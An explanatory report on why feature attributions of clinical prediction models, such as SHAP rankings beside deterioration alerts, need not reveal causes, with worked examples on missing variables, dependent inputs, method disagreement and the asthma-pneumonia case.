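# Why explanations of clinical machine-learning models differ from true causes: missing features, dependent inputs and data errors

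## What does a feature attribution claim, and what would a causal claim add?

A clinical prediction model is a formula that uses a patient's hospital records to estimate the probability of a later event, such as death, readmission or a move to intensive care. Developers fit it to data from past patients whose outcomes they know. The data come from the electronic health record, the hospital's digital record of measurements, diagnoses, orders and treatments. Each item the model uses, such as age, heart rate or a blood test, is a feature. Many of these formulas are too complicated to read directly, so developers often use a second program, a feature attribution method, to give each feature a number for its share in the prediction. The results usually appear on screen as a ranked list or a row of bars next to the risk score.

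*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes the Epic Deterioration Index, a prediction model that hundreds of hospitals use. The model combines 31 measures from the patient's record into a score between 0 and 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. At Stanford Hospital, a score of 65 triggered an alert to the patient's nurse and physician, who were then supposed to meet and work through a checklist of possible reasons for the decline. A list of "contributing features" would reach them while they are looking for causes.

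### One alert, three readings

Suppose a hypothetical patient's score on such a ward crosses the threshold, and the display lists low blood pressure first and fast breathing second. This ranking is realistic, as *Prediction cardiovascular deterioration in a paediatric intensive care unit (PicEWS)* also found that the most important features of a deterioration model related to blood pressure, including how much it varied and how often staff entered it. A clinician could interpret the first item on the display in three ways.

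- **The model reading:** the blood pressure entry pushed this patient's score up, compared with the average patient.
- **The association reading:** patients with low blood pressure deteriorate more often than other patients.
- **The causal reading:** raising this patient's blood pressure would lower the risk.

*Causality in Explainable AI*, from CHAI, a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, gives the example of a sepsis alert whose explanation ranks low blood pressure first. It describes the temptation to turn that ranking into a clinical story about what the disease is doing. Only such a causal reading would justify giving a drug to raise the pressure. The attribution is not evidence for the story, though the story may be true.

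In real data, an attribution can hold as a claim about the model but look doubtful as a claim about association. Age is an example in *A novel use of AI for prediction of clinical deterioration* (Kauffman, Lazarević and colleagues, 2026), which fitted models to 2,711 patient records from a Toronto hospital for rehabilitation and long-term care. The study explained its best model with SHAP, a widely used family of attribution methods, and age had the fourth-largest upward contribution on average. But when tested alone, age barely separated the patients who deteriorated from the rest, with an odds ratio of 1.02 for each standard deviation of age (95% interval 0.93 to 1.12). A simple regression can miss a curved relationship, so age may still matter in some range.

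The same study gives a clear example of an association that is not plausibly causal. Patients who took vitamins at home had 4.69 times the odds of deteriorating, and those with an antacid prescription on the day of discharge had 2.73 times the odds. This does not justify stopping the vitamins, which more likely mark people who were already frail. Kauffman and colleagues describe their findings only as statistical associations and add that they cannot separate a patient's decline from the reaction of worried staff. That caution matters because staff decide whether to discharge a patient to an emergency department, which was the study's outcome.

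*Time-updated explainable machine learning predicts short-term mortality in peritoneal dialysis patients* ranks features by SHAP and then calls the leading modifiable ones, including C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation), albumin and haemoglobin, "actionable intervention targets". Some of them may well be good targets, but a SHAP ranking cannot show that they are.

### Computing an attribution

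A global attribution describes a model's behaviour across a population, and a local attribution, such as the bedside list, describes one prediction. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the average risk is 10% and one patient's is 15%. The difference of five percentage points is the sum of +2 for age, +4 for blood pressure and −1 for current medications.

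A linear model's prediction is easy to break down by feature. As Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) explain in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, each regression coefficient serves as a global attribution, and the coefficient times the patient's value can serve as a local one. Neural networks and collections of decision trees have no single coefficient per feature. Gradient-based methods instead start from the slope of the prediction, which is how fast it changes when one input changes slightly. One of them, integrated gradients, adds up those slopes along a straight line from a reference patient to the actual patient.

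SHAP rests on the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. Chen and colleagues explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. To pay one employee fairly, take every possible group of the others, note how much the profit rises when this employee joins, and average the rises. In a prediction model the features take the place of the employees and the prediction takes the place of the profit:

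$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here F is the set of all features, and S is any group of them that leaves out feature i. v(S) is the average prediction when the features in S keep this patient's values and the others vary as they do among patients. The bracket is the change in that average when feature i joins S. The fraction weights this change by the probability that, in a random ordering of all the features, exactly those in S come before i.

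An invented model with two inputs shows the arithmetic. Let B be systolic blood pressure, with an average of 120, and R the number of breaths per minute, with an average of 18. Suppose the two are independent, and the predicted risk in per cent is

$$f(B,R)=8+0.2\,(120-B)+0.5\,(R-18)+0.025\,(120-B)(R-18).$$

The last term adds risk when pressure is low and breathing is fast together. Our patient has B = 90 and R = 26, so the risk is 8 + 6 + 4 + 6 = 24%. With neither value known, the average prediction is 8%. With only the blood pressure known it is 14%, and with only the breathing rate known it is 12%. Two features allow two orders, each with weight one half:

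$$\phi_B=\tfrac12(14-8)+\tfrac12(24-12)=9,\qquad \phi_R=\tfrac12(12-8)+\tfrac12(24-14)=7.$$

The display would show +9 for blood pressure and +7 for breathing, and 8 + 9 + 7 gives the 24%. Integrated gradients, started from the average patient, gives the same two values here. Without the last term of the formula, the values would be 6 and 4, each a coefficient times the distance from the average. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, gives this rule for linear models with independent inputs. When inputs are not independent, the answer also depends on which patients supply the values for the left-out features, and the marginal and conditional versions of the Shapley value differ.

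Lundberg and Lee also proved that only one way of dividing the credit, Shapley values, satisfies three reasonable conditions, including that the shares add up to the prediction. This is a good argument for using Shapley values to divide a prediction among its features. But the conditions concern only the model and its explanation, not the patient.

Even as a description of the model alone, a feature's attribution may not match how much the prediction changes when that feature is changed. For a patient with the same blood pressure of 90 who breathes only 10 times a minute, the same model predicts a risk of 8 + 6 − 4 − 6 = 4%. The formula attributes ½(14 − 8) + ½(4 − 4) = +3 percentage points of that risk to blood pressure, but replacing the 90 with a normal 120 leaves the prediction at 4%.

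*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same mistake with a heart disease model. A doctor sees that a 43-year-old has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age and that the value for 53-year-olds is about zero, and concludes that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older. The paper shows a case in which the plotted SHAP values rise with age while the model's prediction for the patient falls. The doctor's inference is safe in general only for additive models, which sum a separate function of each feature, with no interactions.

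### What a causal claim adds

A causal effect is how much an outcome would change if a variable were set to a different value. If Y(1) is a patient's outcome with a treatment and Y(0) is the outcome without it, the average effect in a population is E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E stands for the average. In *Causal evidence in health decision making*, Kühne, Schomaker and colleagues (2022) argue that observed data alone cannot answer a causal question, because only one of the two outcomes happens for each person. For example, if someone puts an icepack on an injured knee, nobody can measure how swollen the knee would have been without it.

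The usual notation for setting a variable is the do-operator, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, define do(X = x) as fixing X at the value x and cutting it off from its usual causes. A low blood pressure that a nurse observes gives information about infection, blood loss and the state of the heart, but the same pressure produced by a doctor with a drug does not, because the drug determined it instead of those causes. The risk among patients who have low blood pressure is therefore a different quantity from the risk if everyone were given low blood pressure, and the two can differ greatly.

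Three terms describe how a third variable can stand in relation to a supposed cause and its outcome.

- A **confounder** is a common cause of both. Serious infection lowers blood pressure and raises the risk of death, so the two go together even if the pressure itself does no harm.
- A **mediator** lies on the path between them. Smoking in pregnancy lowers birthweight, which in turn affects the baby's chance of survival.
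- A **collider** is a common effect. Diabetes raises blood glucose and so does a large breakfast.

To estimate the total effect of a cause, an analyst has to adjust for confounders but not for mediators or colliders. Adjusting for the wrong variables can reverse the apparent effect. Among babies of low birthweight, those whose mothers smoked die less often than those whose mothers did not, as Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018) note in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*. A program that automatically adjusted for birthweight could therefore make smoking appear to protect babies.

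The collider is less intuitive. In Martin and Haufe's example, 15% of patients have diabetes, and glucose equals 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate at breakfast, plus 40 for diabetes, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast is unrelated to who has diabetes. But for a patient with a glucose reading of 149, the probability of diabetes is 99.8% after a breakfast with 60 grams of carbohydrate and 15% after one with 110 grams, because the larger breakfast accounts for more of the reading. A good model will therefore predict a lower risk of diabetes for patients who ate more carbohydrate, and a correct attribution will show a large breakfast reducing that risk.

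Causal claims about hospital care are possible, but they require a different kind of study. Gallo and colleagues tested whether the Stanford alert itself improved patients' outcomes. They compared patients whose highest score fell just short of 65 with patients who just reached it. The two groups should be similar, except that staff received an alert only for the second. At the threshold, emergency team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests were 10.4 percentage points less common with the alert, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 20.1. The estimate is fragile, since the interval included zero when the comparison was widened to patients more than nine points from the threshold. It is still an estimate of the effect of an action, in this case an alert plus a team meeting, but it does not show what raising a patient's blood pressure would do.

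### Why accurate prediction does not need causes

Training a prediction model means searching a large family of formulas for the one with the smallest average prediction error. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) compares this target with the causal one. Training looks for the f that minimises E[ℓ(Y, f(X))], where X is the features, Y is the outcome and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The causal target is the average treatment effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes with and without treatment. The training target includes only features and outcomes as they occurred together, not Y(1) or Y(0).

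Two invented wards illustrate this. Each has 1,000 patients, 200 of them with low blood pressure. On each ward, 46 of those 200 deteriorate (23%), compared with 49 of the other 800 (about 6%). On ward A, low pressure causes the extra deterioration by depriving the organs of blood, and the two groups don't otherwise differ. On ward B, low pressure is harmless, and an unrecorded infection causes the extra deterioration. The infection affects 100 patients, 80 of whom have low pressure. Half of the infected patients deteriorate, compared with 5% of everyone else. Among patients with low pressure, 40 infected and 6 uninfected patients therefore deteriorate, and among the rest, 10 infected and 39 uninfected patients do, which gives the same totals as on ward A.

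If blood pressure is the only input, the best possible model is the same on both wards. It predicts a 23% risk for patients with low pressure and 6% for the rest. The average risk is 9.5%, so the attribution for low pressure is +13.5 points on both wards. But if doctors restored everyone's blood pressure and did nothing else, the 46 cases among the low-pressure patients would fall to about 12 on ward A and stay at 46 on ward B. More patients, a better algorithm or a more exact Shapley calculation would not help tell the wards apart, because the model receives the same records from both.

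Hernán and colleagues argue that once someone has chosen the inputs and the outcome, prediction needs only a large dataset, an algorithm and a measure of accuracy, which can come from the data. The accuracy of a causal estimate can't be measured from the data alone, because it depends on knowledge of how the system works that the data do not contain. In their heart failure example, an earlier hospital stay may be a useful predictor of death, but this does not mean that refusing to admit people would save lives.

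Under certain conditions, a model's attributions do identify causes. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest kind of attribution, which switches one feature from 0 to 1 in the model's input, holds the other features fixed and averages the change in the prediction. They proved that this average differs from zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that no relevant variable is unobserved, no feature is a consequence of the outcome, the patterns of independence in the data match the causal structure, and the model reproduces the true probabilities precisely. Ward B does not meet the first condition, and practically no hospital does. Even where all the conditions hold, the result covers only direct causes. If bleeding caused harm only through low blood pressure, and the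 model had both as features, bleeding would score zero. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that studies rarely state the assumptions that would make an attribution causal, and that these assumptions hold even less often than they are stated.

### From the patient to the explanation

There are four steps between the patient's illness and the list on the screen. Explanations differ from causes for three main reasons: some causes and treatments are absent from the data, inputs depend on one another, and some values are missing, wrong or contradictory. Each of these problems arises at particular steps.

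1. **The body and its care.** Disease, physiology and treatment act on one another, and this is where causal effects are found. Dependence between inputs begins here as well, since a single infection shifts blood pressure, pulse and breathing together.
2. **The record.** Staff and devices write down part of what happened. Causes and treatments that nobody entered drop out at this point, and missing, wrong and contradictory values come in.
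3. **The fitted model.** Developers choose features, fill the gaps with estimates and minimise prediction error. An absent cause now shows up as weight on whatever recorded variable stands in for it, as infection did through blood pressure on ward B. Where two inputs carry nearly the same information, the data barely settle how to divide the weight between them.
4. **The attribution.** A program varies the inputs and splits the credit. Dependence between inputs matters a second time, because the split changes with the rule for replacing left-out features. A value that somebody estimated gets credit in the same way as one that somebody measured.

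Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, insist on separate symbols for a patient's true features and the inputs given to the algorithm. The inputs trivially cause the output, whatever the causal relations among the true features. A doctor who gives a drug acts on the patient's true features, whereas attribution software changes only the numbers given to the algorithm.

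An explanation can therefore fail in two unrelated ways. First, it can misreport the model. If a display gave breathing an attribution of zero for the patient with a 24% risk, it would be wrong, and anyone with the formula could catch the error by recomputing. Second, it can report the model correctly when the model's associations are not causal, as with the +13.5 on ward B. Checking the attribution against the model cannot reveal this second kind of failure.

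CHAI illustrates a correct but non-causal explanation. A model that looked for a type of brain cancer in scans classified one image correctly, and an explanation tool called ReX showed that it had relied on the patient's eyeball. Eyeballs do not cause brain tumours, but the explanation accurately described what the model had used. If the tool had highlighted the tumour instead, its explanation would have looked more sensible but been less accurate. Models commonly have this flaw, so developers in brain imaging now digitally remove features such as eyes and skulls from scans before training.

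## Do explanations of clinical models agree with each other and with clinicians?

Besides recomputing an attribution from the model, researchers can easily check it by comparing it with the output of another explanation method or by asking clinicians whether it makes sense. In *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR* (2023), Brankovic, Huang and colleagues did both with electronic medical records (EMR) from two hospitals in Queensland, Australia. This report takes its division of the problem into missing features, dependent inputs and data errors from that paper.

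### The Queensland comparison

One task was to predict whether a child would return to Queensland Children's Hospital within 30 days of leaving, using demographics, earlier stays, medications and pathology tests. The other was to predict whether an adult on the wards of Princess Alexandra Hospital in Brisbane would trigger a "red flag" deterioration alert in the next eight hours, using vital signs, age, sex and length of stay.

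The researchers fitted three kinds of model to each dataset. L1 logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. XGBoost combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. A convolutional neural network learns its own features by combining the inputs.

For explanations, they used the regression's coefficients, SHAP, and Deep Taylor Decomposition, which works backwards through a neural network and divides each neuron's output among its inputs. They added up the explanations for individual patients to get an overall ranking. These were the top five features for deterioration:

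| Rank | SHAP | L1 coefficients | Deep Taylor Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Length of stay | Length of stay | Level of consciousness |
| 2 | SpO2 (oxygen saturation) | SpO2 | Oxygen flow rate |
| 3 | Systolic blood pressure | Number of systolic pressure readings | Number of measured events |
| 4 | Number of recorded vital signs | Number of breathing rate readings | Number of recorded vital signs |
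| 5 | Lowest SpO2 | Diastolic blood pressure | SpO2 |

Feature agreement is the fraction of features that two top-n lists have in common, and rank agreement is the fraction that also have the same position. If A and B are the two lists, and A(k) is the feature at rank k in A, then

$$\mathrm{FA}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{n},\qquad \mathrm{RA}=\frac{\#\{k\le n: A(k)=B(k)\}}{n}.$$

SHAP and Deep Taylor Decomposition share SpO2 and the number of recorded vital signs, so their feature agreement is 2/5. Only the number of recorded vital signs has the same rank in both, so their rank agreement is 1/5. SHAP and the L1 coefficients share length of stay and SpO2 at the same ranks, so both measures are 2/5. The L1 coefficients and Deep Taylor Decomposition share only SpO2, at different ranks, so their feature agreement is 1/5 and their rank agreement is 0/5.

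On the readmission lists, feature agreement ranges from 1/5 to 3/5. Rank agreement is 1/5 for every pair of methods, because all three rank the number of previous inpatient stays first and no two agree on any other position. Brankovic and colleagues describe agreement across both tasks as generally poor to moderate.

These are crude measures. They treat systolic pressure and the number of systolic pressure readings as unrelated features, while SpO2 and lowest SpO2 take up two of SHAP's five places. They also ignore how much credit each feature gets. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) shows that when such measures score an explanation against a model's true weights, the score is the same for any model whose two weights are positive and whose first is larger, whether the weights are nearly equal or very far apart.

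The comparison with clinicians gave mixed results. For readmission, senior health administrators had suggested five kinds of predictor: previous inpatient visits, previous emergency visits, age, socioeconomic status and a stay longer than a day. The top five L1 coefficients included only one of these, although clinicians accept regression more readily than other kinds of model. Deep Taylor Decomposition included three. The paper reports that SHAP also included at least three, but the printed SHAP list has only one exact match, or two if length of stay counts as a stay longer than a day.

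For deterioration, the clinical list was much broader, covering consciousness, breathing, oxygen, blood pressure, length of stay and the amount of bedside recording. All fifteen entries in the table fit that list, so each of the three explanations looks reasonable to a clinician even though they disagree with one another. We therefore can't use clinical plausibility to choose between them.

### Did the methods disagree, or the models?

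Brankovic and colleagues suggest three sources of discrepancy. Missing features leave some of the outcome's variation and causes unexplained. Inputs that depend on one another can lead different models to pick different groups of features. Errors and contradictory information can also make outputs differ. These are sensible suggestions from a team that included an intensive care doctor, but they appear only in the paper's discussion. The study did not test them, for example by removing a feature, changing the dependence between inputs or corrupting a record to see whether agreement fell.

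The study's design could also produce disagreement even with perfect data, because every comparison changed both the model and the explanation method. Deep Taylor Decomposition works only on neural networks, and the L1 coefficients come from the regression. SHAP can explain any model, but here it almost certainly explained XGBoost, since its list is identical to the one the same group later published for SHAP on boosted trees.

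The later paper makes it possible to separate the two. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, used the same deterioration data but replaced the convolutional network with a dense one, in which every neuron in a layer connects to every neuron in the next. They applied both SHAP and Deep Taylor Decomposition to it. Computing the two measures from the published top-five lists gives the following:

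| Deterioration lists compared | Model | Method | Feature agreement | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP on XGBoost, Deep Taylor on convolutional network | Different | Different | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| Deep Taylor on convolutional and dense networks | Different | Same | 3/5 | 0/5 |
| SHAP on XGBoost and dense network | Different | Same | 4/5 | 2/5 |
| SHAP and Deep Taylor on dense network | Same | Different | 5/5 | 2/5 |

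For deterioration, the two methods pick the same five features when they explain the same model, so much of the original disagreement probably came from the models. The source of the disagreement is less clear for readmission, where the lists share three of five features whether only the method or only the model changes. All the later lists come from the first of five training runs, and the explanations from Deep Taylor Decomposition varied most between runs.

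The later study dropped rank agreement on the advice of its clinical collaborator. Vital signs tend to change together, so two explanations that rank them differently may point to the same pattern of decline.

### Comparing explanations with the recorded trigger

Unlike most clinical datasets, the deterioration data include a record of which measurement set off each alert. Brankovic, Hassanzadeh and colleagues had built the underlying prediction tool in *Explainable machine learning for real-time deterioration alert prediction to guide pre-emptive treatment* (2022). The hospital already used a rule-based warning system called Between the Flags, which raises a red flag when a vital sign crosses a fixed threshold. The tool uses the previous 24 hours of data to predict that flag two to eight hours ahead. The researchers chose to predict the flag rather than death or cardiac arrest partly because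 staff act on alerts, which distorts the link between abnormal vital signs and later harm.

They trained the tool on 48,298 patients and tested it on 14,387 from the following year. Red flags followed about 8% of records within eight hours, so random guessing would score about 0.08 on the area under the precision–recall curve, a standard measure for rare events. The chosen model, a forest of decision trees, scored 0.53 at eight hours, and logistic regression scored 0.38. The abstract's figure of 100% sensitivity applies only to patients the tool had already placed in its high-risk groups.

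The paper interprets its SHAP displays causally. One patient's leading contributors were a low breathing rate, oxygen saturation, extra oxygen and low systolic pressure, which the paper reads as the kind of respiratory failure that too much opiate medication would cause. It reads another patient's low blood pressure, temperature and heart rate as signs of sepsis or infection. An experienced doctor might well draw the same conclusions, but they come from the reader's medical knowledge, because the model had neither opiates nor infection among its inputs.

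In the 2023 follow-up, Brankovic and colleagues checked whether the top feature in the explanation of each correctly predicted red flag matched the measurement that set off the first flag. That measurement could be blood pressure, pulse, SpO2, breathing rate, coma score or sedation score. A derived feature such as lowest SpO2 counted as a match for SpO2. The match rate was 48% for SHAP on XGBoost, 69% for SHAP on the neural network and 73% for Deep Taylor Decomposition on the neural network.

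The rates rose to between 75% and 80% when the researchers excluded cases where the top feature was administrative, such as length of stay, which can never match a vital sign. This excluded 37% of cases for XGBoost, 13% for the network with SHAP, and 2.7% for Deep Taylor Decomposition. These exclusions account for nearly the whole gap between the methods. For XGBoost, 48% of all cases is 76% of the 63% that remained. But a clinician using the XGBoost display would still see an administrative feature at the top for more than a third of these patients.

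The paper reports that the methods agreed on the top contributor for 84% of patients, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. If XGBoost's explanations put an administrative feature first in 37% of cases and Deep Taylor Decomposition did so in 2.7%, the two could agree on at most about 66% of the same patients.

A 75% match is also hard to judge without knowing how often a fixed guess, such as always naming SpO2, would be right. The triggers that the paper calls "true causes" are causes of the alert. An SpO2 below the threshold triggers the alert by definition, whether the underlying problem is pneumonia, a blood clot or a slipping sensor. The 2024 journal version, *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models*, reports matches between 47% and 80%. It concludes that the explanations are not trustworthy enough to guide treatment, though they may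 give useful insights and help developers find faults in a model.

### Newer evidence on clinical data

Recent studies have more carefully separated the effect of the model from the effect of the explanation method. *Explainability in action* (Qureshi, Noor and colleagues, 2026) applied SHAP and LIME to the same random forest on each of four public health datasets. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the complex model's outputs for slightly altered versions of the patient's data. Rank correlation measures how closely the two methods agree on the order of their top features, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. It averaged 0.66 and 0.46 on two datasets but only 0.16 for breast cancer and 0.08 for diabetic eye disease.

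In the eye disease data, there is good reason to attribute the disagreement to LIME, because its simple model gave the same yes-or-no answer as the forest for only 54% of patients and so described the forest poorly. SHAP's values added up exactly to the forest's predicted probabilities, as they always should, but a correct total does not show whether the split among the features is useful.

Agreement also depends on the model and the patient group. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared between one and four of their top five features, with an average of 4.0 for a random forest and 2.5 for logistic regression. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* (2026) found almost no agreement. The highest rank correlation between any two methods was 0.11. One of these methods,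 permutation importance, measures how much accuracy drops when a feature's values are shuffled among patients, so it would not necessarily match a method that divides a prediction among the features.

The same explanation method can rank features differently for different models, even when the models make the same prediction. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 datasets from medicine and other fields, then compared their SHAP rankings only on cases where all five models gave the same yes-or-no answer. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

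The invented risk formula from earlier, with its extra term for low blood pressure and fast breathing together, shows how this happens. For the patient with a blood pressure of 90 who breathes 10 times a minute, the formula predicts a 4% risk, with +3 points for blood pressure and −7 for breathing. A linear model fitted to the same population would drop the extra term and predict 10%, with +6 for blood pressure and −4 for breathing. If the alert threshold is 15%, neither model raises an alert. The formula's explanation would list breathing first and the linear model's would list blood pressure first, and each would be correct about its own model. The example also shows a weakness in Thackshanaramana's comparison, because models that give the same yes-or-no answer can still predict quite different risks.

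The mix of patients in the training data can also affect explanations. *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data* (2025) used UK primary care records and varied the share of lung cancer cases used for training. As cancer cases became rarer, LIME's top ten features overlapped less with those from a balanced dataset.

Some studies find strong agreement. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* (2026) reports that three explanation techniques agreed closely on models of intensive care deaths in four databases. For one discharge model whose predictions depended only weakly on its inputs, the techniques agreed on the main features but not the minor ones. *Interpretable admission-stage machine learning for early Sepsis-3 identification in the emergency department* (2026) found largely the same leading predictors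 in two models, including age, oxygen saturation and procalcitonin, a blood marker of bacterial infection. A few strong predictors may be enough for explanations to agree on the most important features.

Explanations also vary in how well they agree with clinicians. A 2026 review, *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, reports that Stenwig and colleagues found explanations of intensive care mortality models that differed from one another and in several cases contradicted common medical theory. But *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis* (2026) found that the leading predictors in sepsis models were often clinically plausible.

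Clinicians may not mind the disagreement much. Rahman (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, reports interviews with 14 intensive care doctors and nurses about two correct alerts from the Queensland deterioration tool. In one case, the top factor from one explanation method matched the recorded trigger, but none of the other method's factors did. The participants were not very concerned as long as the alert was accurate, because they would examine the patient anyway. Twelve of the 14 linked their trust to how well the tool fitted their own view of the patient. The interviews did not cover false alarms, where a plausible but wrong explanation might do more harm.

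### Why agreement cannot settle the cause

Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things about the same model, as a Shapley value and the effect of replacing one input do. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement is informative only if the methods explain the same output and use the same reference patient and the same rule for altering inputs. Many published comparisons do not meet these conditions. Even when two methods share these settings, a difference shows only that at least one describes the model incorrectly. Finding out which one requires a separate check, such as the one that showed LIME was wrong on the eye disease data.

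Agreement between explanations is weak evidence about causes because the methods and models usually rely on the same records. On the invented ward B, where an unrecorded infection caused the harm, every method would attribute the model's predictions entirely to blood pressure, the only input.

In a preprint of their agreement study, Brankovic and colleagues set out three conditions for trusting explanations enough to guide treatment. Sufficiently different explanation methods should agree, changing an input should change the model's output in a clinically appropriate way, and the model's results should match real-world results. The model for ward B could meet all three. The methods agree, entering a normal blood pressure lowers the predicted risk, and the predictions match what happened to the patients. In a later benchmark, the group worded the last condition more strictly, requiring the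 model's *adjusted* outcomes to match real results. Testing this on ward B would mean actually raising patients' blood pressure, and the predicted improvement would not appear.

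## What does an explanation show when a cause or treatment was never recorded?

On the invented ward B, an unrecorded infection caused the extra deterioration, but the explanation attributed it to blood pressure. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. For a linear model, a short calculation shows exactly how much of the missing cause's effect is attributed to the recorded feature.

### How a recorded feature takes the credit

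Suppose an outcome Y depends on a recorded feature X and an unrecorded cause U:

$$Y=\alpha+\beta X+\gamma U+\varepsilon$$

Here β is the effect of X itself, γ is the effect of U, and ε is noise unrelated to both. If X and U tend to move together, then X partly predicts U:

$$U=\kappa+\delta X+r$$

The slope δ is the average difference in U between patients who are one unit apart on X, and r is the part of U that X does not predict. Putting the second equation into the first gives

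$$Y=(\alpha+\gamma\kappa)+(\beta+\gamma\delta)X+(\gamma r+\varepsilon).$$

A regression with X as its only input will therefore give X the weight β + γδ, where β is X's own effect, γ is the missing variable's effect, and δ is the slope of the missing variable on X.

On ward B, low blood pressure had no effect of its own, so β = 0. The infection raised the risk from 5% to 50%, so γ is 45 percentage points. Among patients with low pressure, 40% had the infection, compared with 2.5% of the rest, so δ is 0.375. The weight on low pressure is therefore 0 + 45 × 0.375 = 16.9 points, which is the gap between the two groups' risks. The +13.5 points found earlier compares the low-pressure group's risk with the ward's average instead of with the other group's risk.

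Often the missing cause is something that hospitals rarely measure well, such as frailty or the severity of an illness. A recorded variable that predicts the outcome because it stands in for an unrecorded one is called a proxy. The number of medicines a patient uses regularly can be a proxy for frailty. In an invented example, each medicine adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk of death through side effects, frailty adds 15 points, and the share of patients who are frail rises by 4 percentage points with each extra medicine. If frailty is not recorded, the model's weight per medicine is 0.2 + 15 × 0.04 = 0.8 points. For a patient on ten medicines, where the average is five, the explanation would show +4 points. Stopping the five extra medicines would lower the risk by only 1 point, because the other 3 come from frailty.

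The curves of tree-based models and neural networks shift in the same way. The best prediction from X alone is α + βx + γE[U | X = x], so the curve for X also reflects the average amount of U at each value of X. With several recorded features, the effect of the missing cause spreads over all the features that help to predict that cause.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) points out that a linear model can depend on a sensitive feature that its developers deliberately excluded, through other features that correlate with it. In the paper's example, which used data from an American health survey, conditional Shapley values gave body mass index some of the credit for the predictions of a model that did not use it. These values are calculated by withholding some features and filling them in with data from similar people. The method can expose a hidden proxy, but only for a variable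 that was recorded, as body mass index was in the survey.

### Asthma and pneumonia

An unrecorded treatment can reverse the sign of a feature's weight as well as inflate it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case, from an American project in the mid-1990s. The project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

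Asthmatics with pneumonia did die less often than other pneumonia patients. According to Caruana and colleagues, this was because they usually went straight to intensive care, which worked well. If a hospital had treated asthma as a sign of low risk when deciding whom to send home, it would have denied asthmatics the care that lowered their death rate.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. The team still chose logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could see the negative weight and change it. They could have repaired the neural networks for asthma too, but they worried about similar patterns they couldn't see. For example,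 pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more accurate kind of readable model to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, 46 features and a death rate of 10.86%. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features. It reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, and it again found that asthma lowered the risk of death. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the earlier project had not noticed. (Some other odd curves in the model had a different origin, in values that the data coded as zero.)

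Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients with chronic lung disease or chest pain also get earlier and more aggressive care, but they present this as something to investigate. None of the 46 features records treatment, so the model can't be used to test this. Some later evidence suggests the opposite for chronic lung disease. Imperial College London's *Inhaled steroids may reduce risk of death from COVID-19 in asthma patients* reports that, among hospital patients with COVID-19, adults with asthma were more likely to go to critical care than patients without a lung condition, while those with other chronic lung diseases were less likely to. This study covers a different illness decades later, so it is weak evidence about care in the 1980s and 1990s, but it does show that the same explanation about care need not apply to every lung disease.

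In a readable model, an expert can set the asthma term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. This prevents one dangerous prediction, but the size of the new term has to come from outside the data. Deleting the asthma feature and refitting the model is riskier because asthma itself then becomes an omitted variable, and related features such as wheezing, which is also among the 46, can pick up part of its misleading association with lower risk. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing features would change the curves of the others.

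### A worked example of the reversal

The following numbers are invented. Asthma raises the risk of death from pneumonia with or without intensive care, and intensive care lowers the risk for everyone.

| | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death without intensive care | 20% | 12% |
| Risk of death with intensive care | 7% | 4% |
| Share who get intensive care | 90% | 20% |
| Observed risk of death | 8.3% | 10.4% |

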